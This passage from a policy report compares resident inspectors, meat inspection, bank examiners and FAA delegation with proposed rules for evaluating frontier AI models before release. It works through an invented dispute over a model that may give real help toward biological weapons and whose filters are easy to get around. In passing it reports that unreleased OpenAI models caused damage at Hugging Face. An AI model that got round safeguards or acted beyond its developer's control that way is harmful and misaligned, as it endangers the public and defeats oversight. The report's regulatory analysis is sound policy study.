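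Operators pay for these inspections but don't choose the inspectors. The NRC must recover as much of its annual budget as practicable through fees (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). An operator that dislikes a strict inspector can't hire a more lenient one, so the fees don't create the conflict of interest that critics saw when Anthropic paid Accenture directly.

The inspectors usually live near the plant and see its staff every day, so they may come to trust the staff too much. The NRC discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose earlier relationships. It also bars certain of its own employees from owning shares in some nuclear companies. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, each resident inspector spends at least a week a year inspecting another site, and managers assess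 each inspector's objectivity annually, looking for hostility toward the company as well as favoritism.

Rotation is the other main protection. The NRC long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant. This made the job hard to fill because, as Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, inspectors had to keep moving to a new community. In September 2025, the commissioners decided to raise the limit to ten years (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed that year, according to the NRC. An empty post is probably worse than an inspector who stays for an eighth year, but the change gives up some independence to solve a recruitment problem.

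The NRC had already loosened its rotation policy in 2024, when it let managers approve a second tour at the same plant without a gap. The Inspector General also examined an inspector who had finished a tour at one plant and then worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator. The inspector then became resident inspector at the same company's plant next door. Investigators found no breach of policy but said the agency's guidance on objectivity was inconsistent.

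Companies can also influence managers at the regulator who don't work at a plant, and rotating resident inspectors does not prevent this. In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry met NRC managers privately and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can cause fires. A manager stopped the experiments the same day, agreeing that the test procedures were inadequate. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000.

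### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 7, 2002, FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the plant's reactor vessel. Acid in leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the coolant in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

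The plant had a resident inspector throughout. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, found that NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid. They didn't realize how serious these signs could be, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognized the danger. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

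An inspector needs the right expertise as well as access. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a survey of resident inspectors in which 19% felt the agency didn't properly consider people's experience when assigning them to a site. Its author, a former NRC instructor, recalls teaching a course on one type of reactor to a new recruit who had spent 30 years in the industry working only on another type.

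NRC headquarters also missed a chance to stop the reactor. In 2001, after cracked tubes turned up at a different plant, the agency asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy would have had to shut down for the inspection and asked to wait until a refueling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but agreed to let the plant run until mid-February.

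GAO could not judge whether that compromise was reasonable, because the NRC had documented so little of its reasoning. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so it had used rules meant for changing a license. It underestimated the risk, and even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed with that recommendation. It also complained that the draft report didn't give a balanced account of its actions (NRC 2004).

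### Who orders a reactor to stop

A resident inspector can't order a reactor to shut down. The inspector reports problems to NRC managers, and the Commission issues any order. Separating the roles protects operators from an inspector with poor judgment or a grudge, but an inspector with a valid warning also has to persuade several people before anything happens.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. The operator normally has 20 days to demand a hearing. It can also ask the hearing officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. The operator must offer evidence for that claim, but NRC staff have the burden of persuading the officer that the order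 is justified.

The order stays in force while the officer decides. Even if the officer rules for the operator, the order stands until the Commission says otherwise. This protects the public during a dispute but also gives the Commission the last word within the agency on its own order.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase, "adequate evidence," without defining it. Congress could borrow the nuclear rule's description of evidence that isn't adequate. It could also let AI developers go to court sooner, as the nuclear rule does for operators. A decision upholding an order's immediate effect is the NRC's final action on that point, so an operator can normally ask a court to review it.

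### Fewer hours of nuclear inspection

In March 2026, the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to reduce routine inspections. Together with earlier changes and others still proposed, the vote would cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from visiting specialists. The NRC will do other inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

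The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of time and find little. Those are fair reasons to move inspectors to more dangerous problems. But Davis-Besse's operator also had a good record while the reactor's lid was corroding, and that record led the agency to look less closely.

Critics also doubt that the agency will remain independent of the White House, whose executive orders helped prompt the cuts. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison MacFarlane warns of political influence on the regulator and points to the "self-inspections" that overlooked problems before Japan's Fukushima disaster. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find," including significant safety problems.

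### Meat that nobody may sell without an inspector

Under the U.S. Code (2018), nobody may sell meat that requires federal inspection until it has passed. Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, may enter any part of a plant by day or night. The Code requires them to mark meat products "Inspected and passed" or "Inspected and condemned," and the plant must destroy condemned products. If unsanitary conditions contaminate the meat, the Secretary of Agriculture must refuse the "Inspected and passed" mark.

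The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Practice* gives officials four main ways to intervene:

- **Control action:** They stop or slow a production line, reject equipment or hold particular products.
- **Withholding:** They refuse to let the plant put the inspection mark on some or all of its products.
- **Suspension:** They take inspectors away from all or part of the plant.
- **Withdrawal:** The head of FSIS files a complaint to end federal inspection there altogether.

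An inspector can stop a line and tell the plant why on the spot. Suspending inspection has much the same effect as a shutdown order, because the plant can't legally sell meat that hasn't been inspected. The agency doesn't need to prove that anyone has become ill. It can take a control action simply because conditions prevent it from determining whether the meat is safe.

Plants have some protection against a mistaken inspector. They can appeal within 30 days, starting with the inspector's immediate supervisor. If the agency suspends inspection, the plant can request a hearing or agree with officials on conditions for reopening. In less urgent cases, the agency must warn the plant first and normally give it three business days to respond.

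Each plant also writes its own food safety plan, which identifies where contamination could occur and how the company will prevent it. The plan resembles a frontier developer's safety framework, but FSIS can suspend inspection without warning if a plant has no plan. It can also act, after a warning, if repeated failures show that the plan is inadequate. Plants must also meet government salmonella standards, which they can't avoid by editing their own plans.

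The weakness of this system became obvious in 2013, when automatic budget cuts threatened to put meat inspectors on unpaid leave. Plants might have had to stop production even if nothing was wrong with their meat, according to ABC News' *Sequester Meat Shortages Months Away, Says USDA Secretary* (2013). Food Safety News (2013) reported the Agriculture Department's estimate that two weeks without inspectors could cost the industry more than $10 billion. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee complained that the warnings alone had affected prices. Congress then moved money to keep the inspectors at work.

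Under this default, a shortage of inspectors quickly hurts companies, so they have a strong reason to want the agency properly funded. They would have much less reason if they could release their products whenever the regulator missed a deadline.

The U.S. federal government pays for meat inspection, except for overtime and holiday work, under the U.S. Code's *Payment of cost of meat-inspection service; exception*. The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Constituent Update* (2026) announced lower overtime and holiday fees for small plants. In September 2025 the agency had 7,259 permanent employees in the field, according to the USDA, and regulated 7,100 establishments. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to inspect, so hiring enough inspectors should be easier than finding people who understand the technology.

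### Examiners inside large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. Both assign teams of examiners to individual large banks, often for years at a time. The examiners read internal reports, question executives and rate the bank's condition. When they find a weakness, they usually tell the bank in a confidential letter to fix it.

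Only the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, which legally requires the bank to stop a practice. The bank normally gets a hearing first. In urgent cases the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, but the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it. This lets regulators act before a judge does without making the bank wait months to challenge the order in court.

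Banking also provides some of the best-known evidence of regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. People at the New York Fed interviewed for Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, weakened findings to reach a consensus and deferred too much to the banks. One said that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job.

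If capture can happen in three weeks, moving examiners every few years won't prevent it. Beim mostly recommended changing the culture at headquarters, including by hiring people who think independently and encouraging them to speak up. But his report collects insiders' impressions and doesn't measure how often deference changed a decision.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring leniency in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how both judged the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers linked the difference to state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient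 because they hoped for jobs in banking.

This is evidence for having a second regulator with different loyalties examine the same company. It is weaker evidence about rotating individual examiners within one agency, because the state and federal teams each brought their own agency's priorities.

Keeping examiners away from banks isn't a good answer to capture either, because even an examiner who has grown too friendly may prevent more harm than none at all. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied savings and loan associations whose regulator moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of the supervisory staff didn't move with it, and examinations fell sharply. The associations then took more risk than similar lenders elsewhere, which led to costlier failures.

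Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review that April concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or done enough to make it fix the ones they found. They had the authority to go further but kept gathering evidence while the danger grew.

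### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's own engineers decide on the agency's behalf whether particular parts of a new airliner's design meet the rules. The manufacturer still pays and manages these engineers. The FAA supervises their work and makes the final decision on whether to certify the design.

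Delegation is useful because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough specialists to repeat all their work. Most of what these engineers certify is routine, but the FAA may delegate a decision before it understands that the decision involves something new and important.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

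The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, the Inspector General concluded that FAA engineers had a limited understanding of the flight-control software MCAS. Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system, and when it later made the software more powerful, it didn't make clear to the FAA's certification engineers how significant the change was.

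The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had reached similar conclusions in October 2019. It found that the FAA hadn't assessed MCAS as a complete system, and it saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 of these employees.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this but didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

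The FAA was slow to stop the aircraft as well. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Given that estimate, the agency should have used its power to ground the aircraft in December 2018, but it warned pilots and let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had done so.

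Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who exercise its authority and assign them FAA advisers, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The law also limits when the FAA can delegate certification of new safety-critical features it hasn't yet reviewed. Any system of AI regulation based on the FAA, like the one Amodei proposed in June, would need similar limits if developers' employees did some of the testing.

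### Standards that AI evaluators don't have

Inspectors in these industries can usually compare what they see with an established standard. A nuclear plant must meet the conditions of its license, and a bank must hold a minimum amount of capital. Aircraft designers must show that any failure capable of destroying the plane is extremely improbable, which engineers generally take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no comparable limit on the chance of a catastrophe, and METR's team at Anthropic has to design many of its own tests.

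A mature standard also lets outsiders judge the regulator. GAO could criticize the Davis-Besse decision in precise terms because the NRC had a generally accepted level of risk and its own estimate exceeded that level. An auditor today would have much more trouble showing that an official had been too lenient in allowing the release of a dangerous AI model.

Governments need not wait for perfect standards before putting inspectors inside AI companies. Nuclear regulators already had resident inspectors at plants when Three Mile Island led them to rewrite many of their safety rules. They required more thorough examinations of reactor vessels only after Davis-Besse. Inspectors can supply evidence for better standards, but until those standards exist, their employers should expect them to miss some dangers and disagree about others.

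## One disputed release under each set of rules

A developer plans to release a new model on May 15, 2028. On May 1 its outside evaluator reports that the model's filters are easy to get around and that the model probably gives novices real help in making a pathogen, which would put it over the threshold for biological weapons. The developer disagrees, saying that the testers were more skilled than real novices and that published papers contain most of what the model told them.

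The company and the model are invented, but biology tests are inconclusive often enough to make such a dispute likely. In this example, the company is large enough for every rule to cover it, and each bill or proposal has become law.

### What happens after the evaluator's report

If only company policies apply, the developer's executives decide whether to release the model on schedule. An evaluator working under METR's terms with Anthropic could publish a warning, while one working under Apollo's terms with OpenAI might have to leave out the evidence behind it. Under the White House accord, the evaluator's finding should reach a committee of the board, which doesn't have to act on it. CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model but not delay it. The voluntary review in President Trump's executive order covers only hacking.

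Officials might improvise, as they did in June 2026. The Commerce Secretary's letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A similar letter could take this model offline within hours. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that each such action becomes a precedent, and that several actions together can work like a rule before anyone tries to write one.

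California, New York and Illinois would let the model launch. The developer would break their laws only if it had promised in its published framework to wait.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer may launch anyway if the verifier only calls the safeguards inadequate. If the verifier calls the risk imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by May 4, and the Secretary may bar the release. The developer's point about published papers would then matter, because the text from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't count risks from information that people can find in a similar form outside AI models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants officials to be able to get weaknesses fixed before a catastrophe is imminent.

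Under several proposals, the government would test the model but couldn't act on a bad result. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, the developer could release the model once it had taken part in the Energy Department's tests. Under Warner's S. 5061, the NSA would have had the model since April 24, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill wouldn't require approval or make the developer fix anything.

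In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar system in a blueprint for a federal law. CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to launch. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critical reading of the blueprint, compares this arrangement to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement."

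The American AI Security Act would give the NSA more influence because the developer would normally have to carry out its recommendations before launching. If the developer had submitted the model on April 15, the agency's 30 days would end on launch day, and an extension would give it until June 14. Under the Senate draft, officials could block a model they judged unsafe, and the developer could sue.

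Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act on the evaluator's finding, but probably only after the launch. Its October draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. In Europe, the Commission could keep the model off the market if the danger was urgent and there was initial evidence that the developer had broken the AI Act.

Only the bill from Sanders and Casar would clearly delay the model's release. The developer would need approval from a new federal department, which could withhold it while the dispute continued.

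| Rules | Trigger | Checker | Who decides | Showing needed to stop the release | If nobody acts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies with embedded evaluators | The company's own threshold | Developer and the evaluators it chooses | Developer's executives | Whatever persuades them | Release | The board, in some cases |
| White House accord and voluntary testing | Developer's consent | Auditors, CAISI or the British institute | Developer | Whatever persuades the developer | Release | None |
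| Export-control directive | A national security concern | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | None stated in June 2026 | Release | Federal court |
| State laws | A new frontier model | Developer, plus yearly auditors in Illinois | Developer | No power to stop it | Release | Courts, for fines only |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifier's referral or Secretary's own concern | Licensed verifier | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release | Department hearing, then a court once the order is final |
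| S. 2938, S. 5061 and OpenAI's blueprint | A planned release | Energy Department, NSA or CAISI | Developer | At most a skipped test, never a bad result | Release | No safety decision to review |
| American AI Security Act | A first release or substantial modification | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Not yet defined | Release after 30 or 60 days | Not yet defined |
| Senate draft | One of the most capable models | In dispute | Government | That the model is "unsafe" | Release | Federal court |
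| Anthropic's June framework | Release of a covered model | Independent evaluator | An agency | A finding of significant risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Release | Possibly a court |
| Anthropic's October draft | Report of an imminent risk | Registered evaluator | Federal judge | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release | The judge rules before any block |
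| EU AI Act | A model with systemic risk | Developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | European Commission | Urgent risk and initial evidence of a violation | Release | EU courts |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Planned release of certain advanced models | New AI department | New AI department | None, because the developer must win approval | Wait | Not yet clear |

### How sure officials have to be

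Better access gives an evaluator better evidence, but the standard of proof determines what officials can do with it. When dangerous models are rare, even good evidence can fall short of a strict standard. The calculation below shows why, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. So 16 of the 65 flagged models, or about 25%, are dangerous. An evaluator who writes that a flagged model is "probably" dangerous may have forgotten how many false alarms the safe models produce.

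If officials may block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, they have to allow this release. The estimated chance that the model is dangerous is 25%, even though that is about 12 times what it was before the test flagged the model.

A rule that weighs expected harm gives a different answer, because it also considers how much each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *R* the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one. Officials should hold the model if

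*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *R* / *D* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For a flagged model, the right-hand side is 49/16, or about 3.1. Officials should therefore hold the model if a wrongful release would do more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful delay.

Suppose that a dangerous model has a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster in its first year. The expected loss is $10 billion. If delaying a safe model for more tests costs $500 million in lost income and benefits to users, the expected cost of releasing a dangerous one is 20 times as high. With a gap that large, this rule would probably hold the model.

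Suppose the evaluator gets much better access, including training records and conversations with staff, and the test then catches 95% of dangerous models and flags only 2.5% of safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises to 44%. The "more likely than not" rule still releases it, and the expected-harm rule still holds it. In this example, the decision depends on which rule applies, even after a large improvement in access.

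Access would matter more if the two harms were closer in size. If a wrongful release did only twice as much harm as a wrongful delay, the expected-harm rule would release the model on the original evidence and hold it on the better evidence. Access also helps evaluators flag dangerous models, and no standard of proof can stop a model that nobody has flagged. The original test misses four of the 20 dangerous models, and the improved one misses only one.

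The answer moves as follows when one number changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Hold if a wrongful release costs more than this many times a wrongful delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 25% | 3.1 |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 14% | 6.2 |
| 5% of models are dangerous | 46% | 1.2 |
| 10% of models are dangerous | 64% | 0.6 |
| Test catches 50% of dangerous models | 17% | 4.9 |
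| Test catches 95% of dangerous models | 28% | 2.6 |
| Test flags 1% of safe models | 62% | 0.6 |
| Test flags 10% of safe models | 14% | 6.1 |

Catching more of the dangerous models does little to raise the chance that a flagged model is dangerous. Even a test that caught all of them would raise that chance only to 29%. The false alarm rate matters much more, and so does the share of all models that are dangerous. With the original test, a flagged model is more likely than not to be dangerous only if at least 6% of all models are.

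The developer and the evaluator may therefore be disagreeing about that starting figure without realizing it. Two percent might be right for frontier models in general but too low for one whose predecessor barely stayed below the threshold. If 20% of such models are dangerous, a flagged one has an 80% chance of being dangerous, and either rule would hold it.

Making the developer prove safety isn't enough to change the result either. A flagged model is still about 75% likely to be safe, so the developer could meet a "more likely than not" standard. If the standard were a 99% chance of safety, a flagged model would fail, but an unflagged one would pass because only four of the 935 unflagged models are dangerous.

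The FRONTIER Act holds the verifier and the Secretary to different standards. The verifier weighs benefits against risks, which is close to the expected-harm rule, while the Secretary has to find an imminent catastrophic risk. So a verifier could correctly fail this model and the Secretary could correctly let it launch. The Secretary can settle some arguments in advance by publishing methods for judging such a risk. The department must then apply those methods to the model before making the finding for a final order, though not before a provisional one.

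No official could just put real numbers into the formula. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that limits on estimated risk may tempt companies to produce artificially low figures. British nuclear regulators can treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, but frontier AI lacks the operating record needed to calculate such figures.

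Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. For this dispute, that suggests a regulator should compare the harm from the two mistakes before a dispute arises over any particular model. It could then write a rule such as "hold the model if there is a substantial chance that it crosses the threshold." The developer could still dispute the test result, but it couldn't argue two weeks before launch that a one-in-four chance of danger is too small to matter.

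### Whether a disputed model should wait

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system for frontier AI, begins with an American company that sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

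Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject one. It extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after another drug, thalidomide, had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA about as little time as the FDA had in 1938, and the NSA would be relying on a much less mature science of testing.

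*Certified Safe* argues that approval suits frontier AI because there are few models to review and developers know far more about them than the government does. The second point is particularly strong, because a developer that needs approval has to share what it knows, while one that can launch without approval may benefit from saying little.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want evaluators to be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information. Whether this works depends on whether a model can be released after such a report. Suppose the developer refuses to share the records of its own biology tests, and the evaluator can't reach a conclusion. If release is the default, the model launches on May 15 and the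 developer has gained by refusing. If the model has to wait, the developer will probably share the records quickly.

The main argument against a hold is that it delays safe models. With the original numbers, only about 0.4% of unflagged models are dangerous, so holding one makes sense only if a wrongful release does more than about 230 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. If the ratio is 20, officials should hold flagged models and allow the release of the others. Someone who expects a disaster to do far more than $1 trillion in damage, or thinks a disaster is far more likely, could still reasonably want to hold every model.

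A shortage of evaluators would make delays worse. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and existing contractors. OpenAI's blueprint deals with shortages by letting a developer launch without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. Khan suggests replacing that automatic release with a time-limited extension. She also notes that with only about five frontier labs, the government could test their models itself instead of waiting for a private testing industry to develop.

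Supporters of regulatory markets, the idea behind the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, would rather build that industry. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that competition among private regulators would attract money and talent to the work. If it did, delays would be shorter and a hold would be less burdensome.

But under *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, developers could also switch regulators, and a hold would give them a strong reason to look for a lenient one. Suppose the model is dangerous and the developer can try two more evaluators, each of which independently misses 20% of dangerous models. There is a 36% chance that at least one clears it. To prevent this, regulators would have to see every result, not only the favorable one. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models how such a market might behave, also asks whether new private regulators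 could survive or avoid being bought by AI companies. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, one of its own evaluators, makes such a purchase a fair concern.

A second opinion is much more useful when the developer doesn't choose who gives it. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to a panel of other licensed evaluators, paid from a common fund. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 25% to 84%, and even a "more likely than not" rule would hold the model back. If the second test clears it, the chance falls to about 6%, and the expected-harm rule would release it unless a wrongful release did more than about 15 times as much harm as a wrongful delay.

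These figures assume that the two evaluators don't make the same mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' employees often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. If both evaluators overestimate what a novice can do in a laboratory, the second flag adds little to the first.

The developer might also try to fix the problem, say by retraining the filters and delivering a new version on May 10. The evaluator's finding applied to the old version, so someone has to test the new one, with five days left. The developer gains from delivering the repair late if the launch date is fixed, but from delivering it early if the launch has to wait for the new test.

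A short hold that begins when a qualified evaluator flags a model therefore seems better than either extreme. It might last 30 days, long enough for a second test, after which an official would have to approve the model or block it and give reasons. None of the rules above works quite this way. The drawback is that about three in four of these holds would delay a safe model.

### Competitors abroad and published weights

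If the Secretary of Commerce barred the release in the United States, the developer couldn't avoid the order by launching only in Canada, because the FRONTIER Act also covers making a model available in foreign commerce. A domestic hold on a model that runs on the company's own computers may affect the whole world, as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

An American order wouldn't stop a foreign company from releasing a similar model, which limits how much harm the order can prevent. Suppose the $10 billion expected loss is spread evenly over the year. If a foreign competitor would release an equally dangerous model two months later, holding the American one prevents only about $1.7 billion of expected harm. That is 3.3 times the $500 million cost of delay, barely enough to justify the hold.

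Developers have a reason to claim that a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous, so officials should ask for evidence. The competitor's model might be weaker or have better filters. The competitor's government might also hold the model back once it learned of the American evaluator's concerns.

The case for waiting is stronger if the developer publishes the weights. If the model is dangerous but stays on the developer's computers, and officials withdraw it after a month, the expected loss is about $830 million, or 1.7 times the cost of delay. Because the chance of danger is only 25%, the expected-harm rule would let it launch. If the model is dangerous and its weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and the expected loss is $10 billion in the first year alone. Officials should then hold the model on the same evidence.

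It would make sense for the law to require less proof to block the publication of weights than to block a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw. The calculation for the hosted model is optimistic, though, because it assumes that officials discover the danger within a month. Someone could get instructions from the model in the first week and not use them for a year.

Duties that apply after release help even less when a model's weights are published. Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents involving copies on other people's computers, so it can't report them. She also argues that holding a developer liable after a biological or loss-of-control disaster doesn't undo the disaster.

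### Harm before launch day

By May 1 the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, perhaps in a version without the filters that worried the evaluator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that requiring a license only for release may be inadequate. Someone could steal or leak a model before release, or its developer might use it to create other products without ever releasing it widely.

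Holding the launch until June 14 would do nothing about either problem. It could even lead the company to use the model more heavily internally, to get some return from an expensive model it couldn't sell. For biological weapons, the greater danger before release is probably theft, because few employees would want to make a pathogen but a thief could pass the weights to anyone. For hacking and loss of control, the model may do the damage itself, as OpenAI's unreleased models did at Hugging Face.

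An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict internal use as well as release. The ban in S. 2938 couldn't restrict internal use, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover a model that its developer is still testing.

*Certified Safe* would involve the regulator much earlier. A developer would need authorization before starting a very large training run, and would have to agree on security measures and provide estimates of how the model's abilities would progress. While training continued under supervision, the regulator would set the requirements the model had to meet before release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met them.

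This would protect the weights sooner, but the regulator would have to authorize training before anyone knew what the model could do. The regulator would also have trouble detecting a company that used the model internally without permission. *Certified Safe* lists this problem among the main obstacles to its own plan and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

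It also suggests estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training. In this dispute, a test in January might have shown that the model was approaching the biology threshold. The developer and the evaluator would still have disagreed about what the result meant, but they would have had four months to run more tests and repair the filters before May 15.
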